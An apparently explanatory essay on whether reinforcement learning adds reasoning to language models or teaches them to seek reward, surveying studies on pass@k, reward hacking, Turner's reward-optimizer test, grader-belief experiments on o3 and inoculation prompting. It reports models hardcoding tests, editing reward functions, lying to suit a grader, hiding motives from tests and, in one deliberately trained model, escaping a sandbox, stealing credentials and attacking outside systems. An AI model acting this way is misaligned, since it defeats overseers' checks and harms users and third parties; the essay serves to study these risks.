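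The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, pass@1 rises to 60% while pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

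Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models on mathematics and programming problems when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them when each had hundreds. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning.

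A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training but right afterwards. The base model had failed them when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled its answers instead, it was right 23.5% of the time and solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts. The paper also found that most of the early gain came from better formatting, but that much longer training, 2,000 further steps, modestly improved reasoning.

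Supporters of the opposite view also say that training has to last long enough. The developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, reported in 2025 that it expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum. A curriculum might work like the intermediate rewards in the two-trick example, by making each new success likely enough to be sampled.

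In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, the successor to ProRL, with the base models they were trained from. Each model wrote eight answers to every physics and mathematics problem. Yang separated three ways a trained model could improve: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of its finished answers right, and solving problems on which the base model had finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. Solving such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any problem set, after subtracting the reverse cases. At the length limit used in ProRL v2's training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit.

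The gain was small even though only eight failed attempts were enough to count a problem as unsolvable. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and closer examination confirmed only 3.5% of those cases. But all 20 models started from ones that already reasoned at length and whose abilities distillation had broadened, so the results may understate what training adds to a less developed model.

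Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and gave it help setting them up. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. Turner's argument depends on this mechanism, which Yang observed with correct solutions instead of exploits. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang found no clear benefit on new problems beyond that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

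### A few decisions in a long answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether "amplification" simply means making the base model's most likely answers even more likely. On 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers tried to get the same gain from the base model with power sampling, which favours whole answers that the model already finds likely. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems.

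They then generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% alone. The trained model's later choices contributed more, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect of those choices with simple rules such as inserting "Wait".

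These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 substitutions. At each of those positions the base model preferred a different token, so it would have chosen the trained model's token at most half the time. The probability that it would make all 250 choices is at most about one in 10^75. Any particular long text is improbable, and the base model can reach correct answers in other ways. But training can combine individually common choices into a consistent way of working, even if the base model would almost never make them all in the same answer.

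That resembles the two-trick exploit, where training first made one trick routine and then produced the combination. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that a trained model mostly solves problems the base model can sometimes solve, training can still produce whole answers far outside what the base model usually writes.

### From solutions to exploits

Findings about mathematics probably understate how easily training finds a general-purpose exploit, because a correct solution usually helps with one problem, while a trick that makes every test pass works on all of them. Suppose a run draws 16 answers to each of 3,200 problems, or 51,200 in all. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, we should expect about five correct answers, and they will reinforce five different solutions. If the model tries the same hack at that rate, we should also expect about five successes, but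 all of them will reinforce the same behaviour. The policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:" had found a general-purpose exploit of this kind.

Most of the controlled experiments can be explained by training that reinforced behaviour the model already knew or could easily try, without anything like a search over all possible outputs. The open models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the GPT-OSS models didn't when they had only been trained on text about them. EleutherAI's Qwen models hardly learned exploits they had to work out for themselves. Wen's models already invented evidence before training made them better at it.

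The graphics-processor hack is harder to explain as a trick o3 had already learned, because the answer was in a place specific to that scoring system and o3 had to find it during the task. Training could have led to this hack without reinforcing it specifically, if it had reinforced inspecting a grader and looking for a way around it. GPT-OSS offers some support for this explanation, since it learned from examples of 13 kinds of exploit and then used others without being asked to hack.

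*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from Anthropic. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. The researchers deliberately left the loopholes open, so the result doesn't show how often normal training would produce such a model.

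Some of these attacks took many steps, which makes AlphaStar's hypothetical glitch a less reassuring example. A policy that can plan and read the grader's code might work out a long sequence of exact actions the first time it sees the task, if training has already rewarded it for finding easier ways around other graders.

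## Whether a policy trained on a gameable reward comes to seek reward

A model that reads a grader's code and works out a new hack does some of the searching that the training algorithm can't. If it aims for a high score, it can consider plans that never appeared in a training batch and choose the one it expects the grader to rate highest. The trained agent would then be running the search that Turner and Baker warned about, even though the training algorithm never did. So if the critics' stronger conclusion is right, and training yields agents that aim at the score, that aim would affect which exploits a policy can reach as well as why it uses them.

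### Reward without the task

Turner proposed a behavioural test. Suppose an agent has learned to get pizza because eating it brings reward, and must then choose between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. If it reliably takes the reward in choices of this kind, Turner calls it a reward optimizer, whether or not it has an explicit concept of reward.

In ordinary training, doing the task usually earns the reward, so a policy that seeks working code and one that seeks reward usually behave alike. Even when a test is wrong or easy to tamper with, exploiting it doesn't prove that the policy seeks reward, because the policy may have learned only a specific behavior, such as skipping difficult tests.

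Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help in telling whether it seeks reward. Turner lists four things that a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X" could reflect. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how AIs talk in the texts it has read, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake. Turner's 2022 essay argued against only the last possibility.

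A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

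### Turner's later essay

When language models began hacking their rewards often, people asked Turner whether this refuted him. He drafted a post admitting that he had been partly wrong, then decided that he hadn't been. He had claimed that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake. In his view, a model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests is engaged in specification gaming, which means finding an unintended solution to its task. A counterexample would be a model that overwrites its reward function to return the largest possible number, or that searches for whatever input its reward model scores highest.

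Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study in which researchers trained language models on a series of environments that were easy to game. *Honesty to Subterfuge* summarises the result as showing that such training can lead models to edit their own reward function, or to alter a checklist so that they look more successful. Turner stresses that models rarely edited the reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was clearly broken. A model that cared mainly about reward should have edited it far more often, unless it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to get caught.

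The low rate is weaker evidence about what further training would do. At a rate of 8 in 33,000, the earlier example run of 51,200 samples would contain about 12 cases of tampering. If tampering raised the score, the updates could reinforce it, whatever the model's motive.

Turner thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model is pretrained on text about reward, so it may already have such thoughts when reinforcement learning begins. That text also includes claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and the model may come to fit the stereotype. Language models have also turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so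 a developer who wanted a model to prioritise reward could perhaps just tell it to.

He still predicts that nobody will train a system with reinforcement learning and find that it has spontaneously become a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result must meet three conditions:

- The system chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
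- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second prediction, about the cause, requires the same result plus evidence that the model isn't just acting out what it has read about AI. Researchers could supply this evidence by finding the same behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI.

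The third condition makes the first prediction harder to refute than the pizza test suggests. A model that ignored its user to satisfy a scoring rule would have chosen reward over the task, but it wouldn't refute the prediction if it left the scoring alone.

### A reward-maximizer inside the policy

Turner had limited his claim to "model-free" training, in which the algorithm doesn't plan with a model of its environment. Policy-gradient methods are usually model-free. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the claim fails even for model-free training, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that does its own planning.

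Branwen's example has two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. A simple network with no memory learns by policy gradient to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the rewards and stops training, the network keeps pulling the left lever forever. If training resumes, it has to unlearn the habit slowly.

A second network, with a memory and a record of its past rewards, is trained with the same algorithm while the payouts occasionally swap. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but when the payouts swap again, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other. It has learned that a run of failures means the payouts have probably swapped. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the training algorithm has produced a policy that itself learns. If the network also had an input showing which lever currently paid, it could learn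 to switch without failing once.

Branwen notes that training can also do the reverse and replace a planner with a habit, because planning takes a lot of computation and a simple rule such as "change levers after enough failures" may do just as well. Whether a planner or a habit emerges depends on the tasks, the data and the amount of computation. The example therefore shows that a policy can pursue reward even if its training algorithm doesn't, but not that language models do. Pulling levers has no purpose apart from the reward, so we can't tell from this example whether the second network would give up a task to get more reward.

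The second network also receives its rewards as input, whereas a language model typically isn't shown its score during a training task. But language models can use feedback when they get it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models sometimes gamed their specifications after reflecting repeatedly on the task within a single context, without any training on gameable environments.

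### Motives that earn the same score

Meta-learning shows that training can produce a reward-seeker. To assess when it will, Mallen and Shlegeris consider, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, what actions a pattern of thinking would cause during training and how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence over the finished model. By this measure, reward-seeking, the pursuit of long-term power and a well-chosen set of habits do equally well, because all three can earn the maximum reward.

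Training favors some motives only while the agent's options are limited. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file where developers log its rewards. As long as the best way to raise that number is to pass the tests, the agent acts just like a reward-seeker, and training strengthens the motive. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, it puts its effort into editing instead of passing the tests, and training no longer favors the motive.

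When several motives earn equal reward, which one the policy learns depends on other factors. A network may need fewer parameters to store one general motive than a long list of habits, but habits are quicker to apply. An agent that seeks reward only as a means to power may never have to do anything in training except get reward, so it could gradually lose the goal of power and keep only the reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim to know how these factors balance, but they expect pretraining to matter a good deal, since current models often stay close to the behaviour they learned there.

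Developers can also run Turner's test deliberately, by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. Mallen and Shlegeris call this an "honest test". A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove its reward-seeking. But a model that wants long-term power has a reason to decline, because it wants the developers to release it. Developers who reject every model that accepts may therefore select for models that hide their motives.

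The behavioral selection model treats training as a single selection process with fixed rules. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that it won't help much if the order of the updates matters greatly. For example, a few early penalties might stop a policy from ever trying a hack again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. This possibility is close to Turner's chisel account. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of an AI's motives. He also expects AIs to pass motives to one another after release, much as people do through culture.

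One reader of the original essay proposed rewarding models for arbitrary or misaligned behaviour to see which would follow the reward. The reader guessed that a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training would follow it much more than most models.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested that checkpoint and three earlier ones, all from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking less strictly than Turner's test does, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can count as reward-seeking whatever its reasons for doing this, and even if it never gives up the task. If a model is reward-seeking in this sense, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change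 its behaviour.

Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because models often treat the prompt as a possible test. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented an invented fact as true. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described these rewards and preferences but never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy then writes far more comprehensions than the second, the model is favouring what the grader rewards over what users prefer.

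The method needs two opposed parties because models assume that authorities agree. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to its training, which had instilled the intended preference less firmly than in the other two versions.

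In the o3 run, the model's average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding evaluations rose between the early and late checkpoints. Its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

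| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty therefore made almost no difference, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

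The same method helps distinguish reward-seeking from a habit of hacking. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until both learned to edit the files containing the tests. On short Python problems where the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the hacking version shifted by 86. Kimi's shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Learning to edit test files would not by itself explain why a model writes lists differently when told that a grader likes comprehensions, so the gpt-oss hacker, at least, had apparently learned something more general.

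Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic that acting on beliefs about the grader increases reward. Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that weren't, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Christiano's argument from lower loss predicts this kind of advantage.

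These results don't meet Turner's conditions. In the promise task, the model gets its reward by finishing the job, so it never has to give up the task for the reward. An example closer to the pizza test is one where a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked that example for its clarity. Across their evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints they examined acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, which is well short of 70%, and suiting a grader is different from interfering with it.

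Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker, which attacked outside companies to get an answer key, comes closer to interference. But Anthropic chose environments it knew were hackable, so it is debatable whether that counts as standard training.

The o3 results are stronger evidence against a weaker claim, that reward only strengthens habits and leaves the policy indifferent to the grader. The late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader affected whether it lied. The method can't show whether the checkpoint sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The trend also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and o3's later safety training may have changed the behaviour. A negative result on another model would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

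### The same scores with a different lesson

Several experiments from 2025 show that scores alone don't determine what a policy learns, because two training runs can give the same scores to the same outputs and still teach different things. In one, described earlier, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner removed a prompt that encouraged cheating, then trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions, and the model cheated more afterwards. They call this swap of prompts recontextualization.

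*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that training on the honest solutions with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model may have learned mainly to cheat when told to. A fairer comparison uses the same honest solutions with and without the prompt. Removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it in every model tested, including models that cheated less after either kind of training than before it.

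Turner counted the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another reader thought it supported only the narrower claim that training on text containing some reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely. Turner's claim is about the computations inside the network, and an update favors whichever computation most easily makes the text more probable, which may not be the one that wrote it. The reader still thought Turner was probably right to a large extent. Training on the same solutions with the reasoning deleted would show how much of the effect came from the written reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be worth doing.

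Inoculation prompting makes the opposite swap, changing the training prompt while keeping the answers the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both traits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

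In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half of the training data made the model answer reliably in French.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure computer code, which tends to make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed nearly all of this wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned to write insecure code. A prompt that specifically described the flawed code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention any flaw failed, so the effect depended on what the instruction meant.

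In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking. Adding instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts reduced how much the models learned the requested behavior.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The policy-gradient formula shows how this could work, because it multiplies the score by ∇ log π(y | x), which depends on the prompt x. In the simplest softmax policy, rewarding an output raises its logit in proportion to 1 − π(y | x). Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 95% of the time when told to cheat. For the same score, the update from a cheating example is then proportional to 0.99 under the neutral prompt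 and 0.05 under the instruction, which is about twenty times smaller.

Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from models tying what they learn to the exact training prompt, as *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues after examining seven experimental setups. When the prompt changes, good traits can fade along with bad ones. Rewording the instruction during training reduced this effect and could restore the good traits, but it also brought back more of the bad ones. Tan and colleagues likewise found that some prompts could still draw misaligned answers from their inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which they hadn't used in training.

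In Tan's experiments the examples were fixed, as if a grader had given each the same positive score. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects what the policy tries. An instruction to cheat makes each update towards cheating smaller, but it also produces many more cheating samples. That may be why inoculation prompts didn't stop the small Olmo model described earlier from learning to hack.

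So what a policy learns depends on the prompt and its own reasoning as well as the reward, as Turner's account predicts. But the experiments don't contradict Christiano's argument that training favours whichever policy has the lower loss. A model that speaks Spanish only when told to and one that always speaks Spanish fit the inoculated examples equally well, so the loss doesn't favour either. An experiment would count against Christiano's argument only if training settled on an honest policy when it could easily have reached a reward-seeking one that scored higher.
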